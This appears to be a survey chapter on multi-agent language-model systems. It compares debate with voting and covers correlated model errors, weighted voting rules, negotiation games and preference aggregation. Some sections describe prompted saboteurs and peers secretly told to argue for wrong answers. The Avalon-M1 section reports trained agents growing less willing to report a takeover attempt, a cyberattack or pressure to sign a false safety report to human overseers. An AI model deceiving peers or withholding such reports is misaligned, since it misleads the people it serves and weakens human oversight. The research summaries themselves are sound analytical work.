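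That test put 250 difficult examination questions to copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Debate scored 56.7 percent, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1 percent and used 29 percent fewer tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, and the data are consistent with debate being up to 3.5 percentage points better. But the five debaters agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers. Anyone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore have been misled more often after the debate.

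Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo debate, replacing each message with one about a different question. Accuracy was 55.0 percent, only slightly below that of the real debate. Most of any gain from debating therefore did not depend on what the other agents said.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting under 980 combinations of settings, with equal token budgets. Voting matched or beat debate in 93 percent of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5 percent. Voting's lead was largest when tokens were scarce and nearly disappeared when they were plentiful. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points wherever there was room to improve, but did no better than a vote among nine independent answers.

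Agents may do better by checking their own work than by debating. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had copies of a model revise their answers for three rounds, either alone or after reading the others' answers. On hard arithmetic problems, Ministral scored 48.3 percent when its copies worked alone and 20.7 percent when they debated, below the 24.7 percent for a single answer. The difference was much smaller for Qwen, which scored 61.0 percent alone and 58.8 percent with debate, but debate used more than three times as many tokens.

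*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, found debate slightly ahead of voting on average under a matched limit, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine earlier studies. Among the comparisons that also reported a vote over several samples, groups of communicating agents beat a single answer in 123, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the groups were compared with the vote. In eight studies, communication did worse on average when the comparison used repeated samples or a matched budget. In the ninth, which compared accuracy at roughly similar cost, communication did better by an average of two points. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the nine are not a fair sample of the literature.

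Most of these tests used small models, and stronger ones may be better at recognizing a good argument. Choi and colleagues tried a model with 32 billion parameters on two tests and found that voting and debate did almost equally well, but this is too little evidence to rule out that debate helps the most capable models. For the models tested so far, getting more independent answers is usually a better use of money than debate.

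### Consensus and ranked ballots

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for ending a discussion in groups of three copies of Llama 3 8B, each playing a different expert. Requiring agreement beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on tests of knowledge but lost to it by an average of 13.2 points on tests of reasoning.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Two thirds of it comes from one set of murder mysteries, where the small model had trouble following the prompt except in the voting groups. A larger version with 70 billion parameters followed the prompt and did not show the large gain. The voting groups also talked for about three rounds before deciding, while the consensus groups talked for 1.4 on average, so the groups differed in how much they discussed as well as in how they decided.

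One of the voting rules asked agents to rank all the proposed solutions. It did not clearly improve on giving each agent one vote:

| Test | One vote each | Ranked ballots |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| StrategyQA (several-step reasoning) | 58.5 | 56.2 |
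| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 55.2 | 52.5 |

Ranked ballots scored higher on only two of the six tests. The differences on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and StrategyQA are within the variation between runs. The differences on the other three tests are larger, with ranked ballots doing better on SQuAD 2.0 but worse on MMLU and MuSR. Rankings have little chance to help in groups of three, because two first places already make a majority, so second choices usually matter only when all three agents favour different answers.

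Rankings could help a larger group. Suppose four of nine agents choose answer X, three choose Y and two choose Z, and Y is right. X wins an ordinary vote. If the two agents who chose Z both put Y second, Y beats X head-to-head by five to four. This works only if agents who miss the right answer tend to rank it second. If they all find the same wrong answer tempting, ranked ballots will add support for that answer instead.

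Approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision 59 percent of the time because the agents tended to approve everything. Limiting discussion was more useful. On StrategyQA, average accuracy rose from 58.3 to 65.7 percent when agents first wrote their own solutions and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

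A shared goal is not enough for a vote to work, because agents who all want the right answer may still all make the same mistake. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Independent agents would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the group is worth

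*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies this formula to panels of language models that judge other models' work.

Measured correlations between models are high enough to make a group equivalent to far fewer independent judges than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five alone to 1.96. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52 and were equivalent to 1.6 independent judges.

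The largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

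The 60 percent is not the *r* in the formula, because it leaves out every question that at least one of the two models answered correctly. Two models could rarely err on the same question but always choose the same wrong answer when they do. The same paper's test of 20 models that rated job applicants gives a closer match to *r*. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models with average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, all 20 models would be worth about 1.5 independent raters. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, since a mistake in one applicant's rating would make all 20 models appear to err in the same direction.

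Replacing weak models with better ones may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from two accurate models. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

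Even the correct *r* does not fully determine how well a vote will do. Consider two large groups that choose between two options. In both, each agent is right 70 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.5:

- In the first group, the agents all copy a single answer on half the questions, and that answer is right 70 percent of the time. On the other half they answer independently. The majority is right on about 85 percent of all questions.
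- The second group faces easy and hard questions. On 54 percent of the questions every agent is right. On the rest, each agent independently has only a 35 percent chance of being right, so the majority is almost always wrong. The vote is right about 54 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one agent.

Hard questions that mislead everybody are therefore more damaging than occasional copying. In a more gradual version of this problem, in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each model errs when a normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model is right with probability α, the error rate of a very large vote approaches

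Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, this is 23 percent. A single model's error rate is 30 percent, so even an unlimited number of models removes less than a quarter of the errors.

### Mixed teams and weighted votes

Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes, much as varied search methods help groups in the Hong–Page model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* provides some support for this. When the first-round majority was wrong, debate corrected it 63.7 percent of the time in mixed teams and 42.9 percent of the time in teams that used only one model. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that combining Llama with a Qwen model reduced the correlation between correct answers by 0.175 and improved the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

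A mixed team can also be worse than its best member. Suppose three agents answer independently and are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time. The majority answer is right 79 percent of the time, because the two weaker agents sometimes outvote the strong one.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, derive better rules. If the agents' errors are independent once we know the right answer, the best possible rule gives an agent with accuracy *x* a weight of

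ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)],

where *K* is the number of options. With two options, the agents in the example get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the strong agent always decides. If their accuracies were 80, 70 and 70 percent, the weights would be 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85, and the two weaker agents could together outvote the stronger one. When all the agents are equally accurate, as with repeated samples from one model, ordinary majority voting is best.

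Developers rarely know how accurate each model is on questions they cannot answer themselves. Ai and colleagues therefore use predictions of how each model will answer, given the others' answers. The idea comes from the *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017 for human groups. It chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Ai and colleagues count, over many questions, how often one model gives a particular answer when another gives the same answer or a different one, rather than asking the models for forecasts.

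Their example has four agents and two options, X and Y. Agents 1 and 2 are always right, while agents 3 and 4 toss coins. Suppose X is right and both coin-tossers say Y, so the vote is tied two to two. To predict whether agent 1 will say X, we average the probabilities implied by the other three agents' answers. Agent 2 said X and always agrees with agent 1, which gives a probability of 1, while the coin-tossers' answers are uninformative and give ½ each. The average is 2/3. The same method gives 2/3 for agent 2 and ½ for each coin-tosser, so the predicted vote is 2⅓ for X and 1⅔ for Y. Since Y got more votes than predicted, the surprisingly popular rule chooses Y, which is wrong.

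Ai and colleagues' *inverse surprising popularity* rule instead makes each prediction as if the other agents had given different answers. If agent 2 had said Y, agent 1 would never have said X, so the average for agent 1 falls to (0 + ½ + ½) / 3 = 1/3. The predicted total for X is now 1⅔, and the rule correctly chooses X. Over all possible coin tosses, this rule is always right, majority voting with random tie-breaks is right 7/8 of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 3/4 of the time.

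In effect, the inverse rule favours agents whose answers tend to match. This makes sense if errors are independent, because two agents' answers can then match more often than chance only by both tracking the truth. If two models instead share their mistakes, the rule may give those mistakes extra support. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cover some dependence, and their rules still beat majority voting when they combined eight models from four families. Their main results used the strongest model from each family:

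| Test | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are small. On MMLU, the best single model still did better than any combination, although developers would need the answers to know which model to choose. All three methods usually failed when at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. In those cases, majority voting was right 17.2 percent of the time, the inverse rule 18.7 percent and the estimated weights 24.8 percent.

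UltraFeedback is also a slightly odd test of accuracy, because the agents have to predict which of two AI answers a rater prefers. If raters want different things, the recorded preference is right for only some of them, and weighting agents by accuracy will favour agents whose taste matches it.

### Facts that nobody puts together

In the experiments so far, all the agents saw the same question. Discussion ought to be more valuable when each agent knows something different. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* by adapting the hidden-profile task from psychology. According to *Consilience* (2026), they tested 15 models from four families and found that groups often had all the necessary facts between them but still agreed on a wrong answer. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably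 better at pooling facts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked more closely at how this happens by having five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five received the same four facts favouring the wrong candidate, and each also received two of six facts favouring the right one.

| Arrangement | Right answer |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
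| Debate with messages from unrelated cases | 24.8% |
| Real debate | 18.2% |
| Independent answers and a vote of five | 7.7% |

Debate did better than voting here, even when the vote had nearly the same token budget. But it did worse than random choice, and slightly worse than when the agents read irrelevant messages instead. Every agent mentioned both of its private facts in only 6 percent of cases. Most agents began with the wrong candidate, and an agent whose four colleagues agreed with it changed its mind only 4 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the messages were irrelevant.

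Human groups also tend to miss the best candidate in such tasks, and Toma and Butera showed that competition makes people withhold facts. These agents were not told to compete, so their failure fits better with the simpler explanation that facts known to everyone dominate the discussion. The detailed results come mainly from one small model. In a further test of 50 cases, DeepSeek-R1 14B was always right when it had all the facts and never right when the group had to combine them.

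### Identical payoffs for matching words

In some tasks, agents have to agree on an answer, but no answer is better than another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies copies of one model playing such a game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and the game continues with new pairs until nearly all choices match.

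An agent with no memory of earlier meetings may already lean towards one word. Flint and colleagues compared these leanings with the final choices of groups of 24, using four models and eleven pairs of words. Some groups amplified their members' leaning. Others strongly favoured one word even though their members had no leaning, or settled on the word their members had initially favoured less. For the pair "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual leaning, but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

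Group size also changed the result. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", individual agents had almost no leaning, but larger groups became more and more likely to choose "African":

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", and the reversal towards "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

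Agents with identical payoffs can fail to settle on the word most of them prefer. The payoffs rank a match on either word equally, so the agents share a common ordering with two outcomes tied at the top, and wanting to match gives them no reason to prefer one over the other. Which word they settle on depends on how they respond to experience, and this can lead them to a word other than their first choice.

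A simplified game shows how. Suppose agents remember only their last meeting. They begin by choosing word A 60 percent of the time. After a match they repeat the word, and after a mismatch they choose A 45 percent of the time. If a share *x* of a large group chooses A, the share in the next round is

*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × 0.45.

The first term counts agents who matched on A, and the second counts those who failed to match and now choose A. Starting from 60 percent, the share choosing A falls to 57.6, 55.2 and 52.7 percent, and eventually to zero. A large group therefore almost always settles on B, although most of its agents began with A. The initial leaning matters more with only two agents, because they both choose A at the first meeting 36 percent of the time and then stay there. Such a pair settles on A 55 percent of the time.

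Flint and colleagues explain their results similarly. Early accidents can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the agents' typical response to experience determines the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The researchers simulated groups instead of running thousands of language models at once. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, used those probabilities in the simulations, and checked that smaller simulations matched direct runs. In a version where agents also exchanged short explanations, groups still developed leanings that their members lacked, and these leanings grew stronger as the groups got larger. Further testing is needed to show whether groups also reverse their members' leanings when they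 can talk.

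## Experiments with AI groups given different objectives

In the experiments described so far, the agents had no reason to want different answers. Researchers have also built groups whose agents have different objectives. An experimenter can write an objective into an agent's prompt, a developer can train one into the model, or the agent can adopt the objective of a person it represents. Most experiments use prompts, because an objective takes only a few lines of text to write and is easy to change between runs. But agents with different prompts often run on the same model, so they may be more similar than their prompts are.

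### Negotiations with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a negotiation game that later researchers have reused. Six agents negotiate over a large project such as an airport. One leads the project and another funds it, while the rest include parties who would benefit, parties who want restrictions and parties the project would harm. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

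All the differences in objectives come from the prompts. Each agent's prompt gives it a secret score for every option and the minimum total it should accept. A whole deal can score at most 100 for any agent. After 24 turns of discussion, the leader proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimums of at least five agents, including the leader and the funder. About 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this condition, so a random deal would pass about 8 percent of the time.

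Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each version 20 times with GPT-4. They told greedy agents to maximize their own scores while still aiming for a deal, and told saboteurs to prevent a deal if they could.

| Objectives in the prompts | Final deal passes |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
| Two parties who benefit are greedy | 65% |
| One saboteur, who picks a victim | 63% |
| One saboteur, with an assigned victim | 58% |
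| One party who wants restrictions is greedy | 57% |
| The leader is greedy | 27% |

With so few runs, only the fall to 27 percent is clearly larger than chance would produce. The saboteur games also had a stricter test, since the deal had to satisfy all five other agents. A greedy leader does the most damage because nobody else can propose the final deal.

The agents in the first row disagree less than one would expect from their score sheets, because they were instructed to give the other parties' scores at least as much weight as their own. If every agent weighted all six parties' scores equally and knew them all, they would all rank the deals by the same total, except that each would refuse deals below its own minimum. With equal weights but secret scores, they would be close to a team in Marschak's sense, and their main difficulty would be not knowing each other's scores.

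How agents reasoned mattered at least as much as their objectives. With all six agents compromising, the pass rate ranged from 15 to 81 percent, depending on which steps the prompt told them to work through in private. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, found a similar effect when agents built on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 chose which group to join. With an ordinary prompt, the agents reached a stable arrangement, in which none would rather switch groups, in 41.8 percent of cases. A prompt that took them through comparing the groups step by step raised this to 73.2 percent.

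### Whether the scores drive the deals

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) repeated the airport-style game with newer models in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, playing ten games with each. GPT-4o mini reached a passing deal in 80 percent of games, but none of its final deals satisfied all six agents. Llama 3.3 70B reached a passing deal in 70 percent.

García and colleagues also questioned whether the agents need to negotiate. The other five agents do not decide how to vote, because the program accepts any deal that meets an agent's minimum. They can only try to persuade the leader, who can already guess much of what they want from names such as "Environmental League". When the leader worked alone, it did about as well as the whole group in many versions of the game. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the agents resolved a conflict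 by talking.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a design in which the other parties vote on each proposal themselves. One party's score sheet gives 44 points to its favourite option on one issue and only 10 to its favourite on another. Such a party should give way on the second issue in return for getting its way on the first. Suppose Ruth has 44 points at stake on cost and 10 on timing, Sam has the reverse, and they disagree about both. If they toss a coin for each issue, each expects 27 points. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, both get 44.

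Agents often miss trades of this kind. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often responded to what the other side valued without securing something they valued in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than the scores. Requiring agents to spell out each exchange before making an offer did not make the agreements more efficient.

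These agents may have pursued high scores but bargained badly, or they may never have adopted the scores as objectives in any strong sense. The results fit both explanations. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also warns that results on such games can change with the model and the set-up, which makes studies difficult to compare.

### Opposed aims in a sales conversation

Two agents with opposed objectives might also agree too easily. Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) argue in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* that such agents drift into an agreement that satisfies neither objective. They base this on earlier work by Chuang and colleagues on groups of language models, and do not test it directly.

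Their own experiment simulates 60,425 visits to a financial services website. The prompts tell one agent to persuade the visitor to contact a financial adviser, and the other to play a visitor with a realistic degree of resistance. Neither agent knows the other's objective. In the baseline, the site agent has only its prompt. In the full system, additional software chooses one of four sales approaches for each visitor and adjusts the conversation as it goes.

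The visitor agreed to contact an adviser, with a real fall in resistance, in 46.1 percent of baseline conversations and 78.1 percent of those with the full system. The baseline figure does not fit the claim about drift very well, because the site agent fully achieved its objective almost half the time. The higher figure is not evidence of a better joint outcome, because the main measure counts only contacts, and Liss and colleagues note that a visitor who prefers to do their own research may be best served by leaving without contacting anyone.

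The software also limits the range of resistance scores that the visitor agent may report on each turn. A success requires this score to fall, and the baseline has no such limits, so part of the improvement could come from the limits. The experiment shows that a designer can steer a conversation between two prompted agents towards one side's goal. It does not establish whether the agents would otherwise reach agreements that serve neither side.

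### Fairness in a hospital

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two agents debate how to share a hospital's resources among eight patients. Over three rounds, each agent proposed an allocation and criticized the other's. The first agent could look up texts on one of six ethical theories. The second either had no theory or was told to put characteristics such as race, age and wealth ahead of medical need, so no debate set two principles of fairness against each other. They ran 600 debates using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, covering 50 sets of patients, six theories and two kinds of opponent.

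Each theory had its own measure of success. The Rawlsian measure, for example, is the smallest share of needs met for any patient. The agents often did worse on their own theory's measure than agents with a different theory did. These are the first agent's scores when its opponent had no theory:

| Theory given to the agent | Its measure | Score with this theory | Best score with another theory |
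|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Expected survival (higher is better) | 5.170 | 5.541 (prioritarian) |
| Egalitarian | Inequality (lower is better) | 0.264 | 0.131 (care ethics) |
| Rawlsian | Smallest share of needs met (higher is better) | 0.668 | 0.743 (prioritarian) |
| Care ethics | Needs met, weighted by vulnerability (higher is better) | 0.934 | 0.946 (egalitarian) |

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged people. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards it no matter which texts they receive. Giving an agent a theory evidently does not make it pursue that theory's goal consistently.

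The measures have problems. A patient's need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one hour of nursing counts the same as forty. In the sample set of patients, five need one of the three intensive-care beds, but there are enough ventilators and operations for everyone who needs them, so by these measures the agents only have to decide which two patients go without a bed. The survival scores above 5 also do not match the stated method, because eight survival chances drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 should add up to about 4 on average.

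Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can lead to a fairer joint allocation than either agent would have reached alone. Their main results offer little support for this, because they give separate scores for the two agents' final allocations and no first-round scores for comparison. Against a biased opponent, the Rawlsian agent's score fell from 0.668 to 0.593, while the opponent ended at 0.061. The first agent scored lower against the biased opponent with all five theories in the results table. The bias may have weakened during the debate, but it clearly survived, and the agent meant to correct it made worse allocations.

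They attribute the remaining disagreement to Arrow's theorem. But the theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible preference profile, so it does not explain why two particular agents failed to agree about eight patients.

### Advisers who argue for a wrong answer

Conflicting objectives can do harm even when the question has a right answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that gives the final answer after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. Between zero and five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. The models included two sizes of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

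With five honest peers, the deciding agent generally did as well as it did alone or slightly better. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Gemma's accuracy fell below 10 percent with five misleading peers. A reasoning model in the deciding role was similarly vulnerable.

Ko and colleagues compare this with human conformity, but an agent that trusted its peers would have good reason to change its mind. Suppose a question has two answers, and the deciding agent thinks it and each peer are independently right 70 percent of the time. If three peers choose X, while two peers and the agent itself favour Y, the evidence is balanced. If four of the five peers choose X, then X is 84 percent likely to be right. The misleading peers are partisans. People in the voting experiments could offset partisans because they knew how many there were, but the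 deciding agent did not have this information.

Other results are harder to defend as good reasoning. A single misleading peer did more damage when its argument was longer, although length alone is not evidence. Larger models were also more persuasive adversaries. In several tasks, misleading peers built on Qwen2.5 14B lowered a Qwen agent's accuracy more than peers built on GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily swayed by arguments from its own family. If so, a group of models from one family could be particularly vulnerable to a misleading member.

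The Qwen and GPT-4o groups combined agents from different developers only in the laboratory. None of these experiments shows how such agents behave when they meet in ordinary use, where they might also have different instructions and employers. The largest group described in these studies had about 10,000 agents, all run by a single developer, OpenAI, for a mathematical proof.

### One reward for the whole group

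Developers can try to prevent such conflicts by training all the agents on the same reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as an organization. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. Training gives every agent the same credit for the organization's total reward, without estimating what each one contributed.

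On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the model scored 23.8 percent as a single agent and 39.0 percent as a group of eight specialists, but the average gain over 16 tests was only 3.6 points. A single agent that wrote as much text as the group achieved about four fifths of the overall gain, and choosing the best of eight independent attempts did about as well as the group. The group's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's estimated time.

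A shared reward removes one reason to compete, because a specialist cannot earn more than its colleagues by hiding a useful fact or claiming credit for it. Such behavior was the problem with Toma and Butera's competitive groups. The agents still face the central problem of team theory, deciding who should do what and who should tell whom. The organization improved at this during training. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, and agents with leading roles became more common in software projects.

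These comparisons do not isolate the effect of sharing the reward, because they do not include an organization whose members earn separate rewards. Qiu and colleagues made that comparison with fewer roles and a much narrower task, and found that a joint reward improved writing. Training also did not make the agents more cooperative in every setting. In Zarov and colleagues' tests of collective action, cooperation still depended on the incentives and on how the rules were enforced.

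A common reward can also leave out things that people care about. Zarov and colleagues tested how the agents responded to a takeover attempt, a cyberattack and pressure to sign a false safety report. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take part. But they became less likely to report the takeover attempt or the cyberattack to a human, which their overseers would probably have wanted them to do. Reporting of the pressure to sign fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for reporting outside the organization, although they did not test this explanation.

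The same problem arises when people disagree about what to reward. Suppose the waterworks trains three agents to minimize the number of days a pump is out of service. Once everyone knows that the shaft is bent, all three agents will recommend plan B. Ruth will still prefer the cheaper plan A, and Tara will still think B is the worst of the three plans. The agents' agreement shows only that whoever wrote the reward chose Sam's ordering. Training on an average of the three people's preferences would be fairer to Ruth and Tara, but somebody would have to choose how much weight to give each person.

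### Choosing for two people

Often a single AI system has to make this choice for people whose tastes differ. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. The conflict came from the people's ratings, although some of the people were imaginary. One experiment used invented ratings from 0 to 10 and the other used real film ratings. In one case the ratings were:

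| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but option D is best for whichever person is less satisfied. Du studied 1,200 such conflicts, in which the two rules pick different winners. When the prompt did not mention how to combine the ratings, the models recommended one option in 93 to 98 percent of cases. When told to leave that decision to the user, they explained what each approach would choose and asked which one to use in all but one case, which came from GPT. When told to decide for themselves, they always made a recommendation.

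Letting the models decide did not lead to a common rule. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the highest total:

| Ratings and instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, no instruction | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Invented, model decides | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films, no instruction | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Films, model decides | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

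Nearly all the other choices went to the option whose lower rating was highest. All three models applied either rule perfectly when Du named it, so a lack of skill does not explain the differences. The models did not each follow a fixed rule either, since repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude.

Asking the user which rule to use makes the choice visible but doesn't settle who should make it. In the example above, the person typing rates C at 1 and D at 4, so they have a reason to ask for the rule that protects the less satisfied person. The other person, who rates C at 9, would prefer the rule that maximizes the total rating. A system that consults only one of them gives that person the power of an agenda-setter. Both rules also assume that a rating of 4 means the same to each person.

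One alternative is to give each person or interest a separate agent and let the agents vote. Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, propose this for services such as travel recommendations, where tourists, hotels and local residents want different things. They have not tested it, but they describe an earlier comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, in which a language model acting as mediator could favour marginalized groups, while voting tended to increase total utility. The comparison used only one voting rule, and social choice theory leads us to expect different winners under other rules.

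Another possibility is to give up on a single agreement. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) built agents from real people's survey answers, using mathematical models instead of language models. Each agent has weights for values such as safety and tradition, and a limit on how far it will move from them. Agents with similar values form groups, and each group reaches its own agreement. By the researchers' measure, people were better off than under a single agreement. This is not very surprising, since the measure rewards closeness to a person's original values, and several agreements can be closer to everyone than one. The method suits decisions that groups can make separately, but not those that require one shared choice, such as which repair a waterworks should make to a broken pump.

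In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargaining in groups preferred an AI adviser, but they achieved the highest welfare when an AI delegate acted for them without asking for approval. People with advisers often changed or ignored good proposals. They may have been mistaken, or they may have valued deciding for themselves, which a measure of bargaining gains would not include.

### From prompted roles to trained objectives

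Prompts affect what agents try to achieve. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not tell their greedy agents or saboteurs which deals to propose, but the GPT-4 agents made proposals that suited their roles. Greedy agents asked for more while looking for a deal others might accept, and saboteurs proposed deals that were bad for the rest of the group. GPT-3.5 agents failed to match their proposals to their roles.

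Agents follow the prompt less closely when making finer trade-offs. The hospital agents did not consistently pursue their assigned theories, and Cosentino and colleagues' bargaining agents gave more weight to opening offers than to their own scores. Mahajan and colleagues found that giving a model an explicit ranking of values did not reliably make its choices match that ranking. Agents given six different score sheets may therefore disagree less than the scores imply.

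Training could make a conflict worse. An agent rewarded for high scores over thousands of negotiations might learn to exploit the other agents' concessions, and it might keep doing so when a user asked it to compromise. The prompted agents had no such training, and they ran on models trained to be helpful, which might make them give way sooner than agents trained on opposed objectives.

Prompted roles can exaggerate conflict too. An agent prompted to act as a saboteur and not care about fairness has a much more extreme objective than a developer would normally train into a commercial system. The measured differences between existing models are mostly in how they trade off values they share. A group of such models might disagree about how cautious to be even if no member's objective is to make the project fail.

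Avalon-M1 suggests a further difference between training and prompting, because its agents' reporting to humans changed during training even though reporting was not part of the reward. Telling untrained agents that they share a reward might not have the same effect. Prompted agents could therefore imitate an objective perfectly and still not show the side effects of training on it.

Researchers could use Abdelnabi and colleagues' game to test directly whether agents trained on an objective bargain differently from agents given it in a prompt. They could put the six score sheets in one group's prompts, train a second group's agents on the same scores without showing them any numbers, then ask both groups to compromise and compare the deals. None of the experiments described here does this, so the pass rates for greedy agents and saboteurs are better evidence of how language models play roles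 than of what trained opponents would do.
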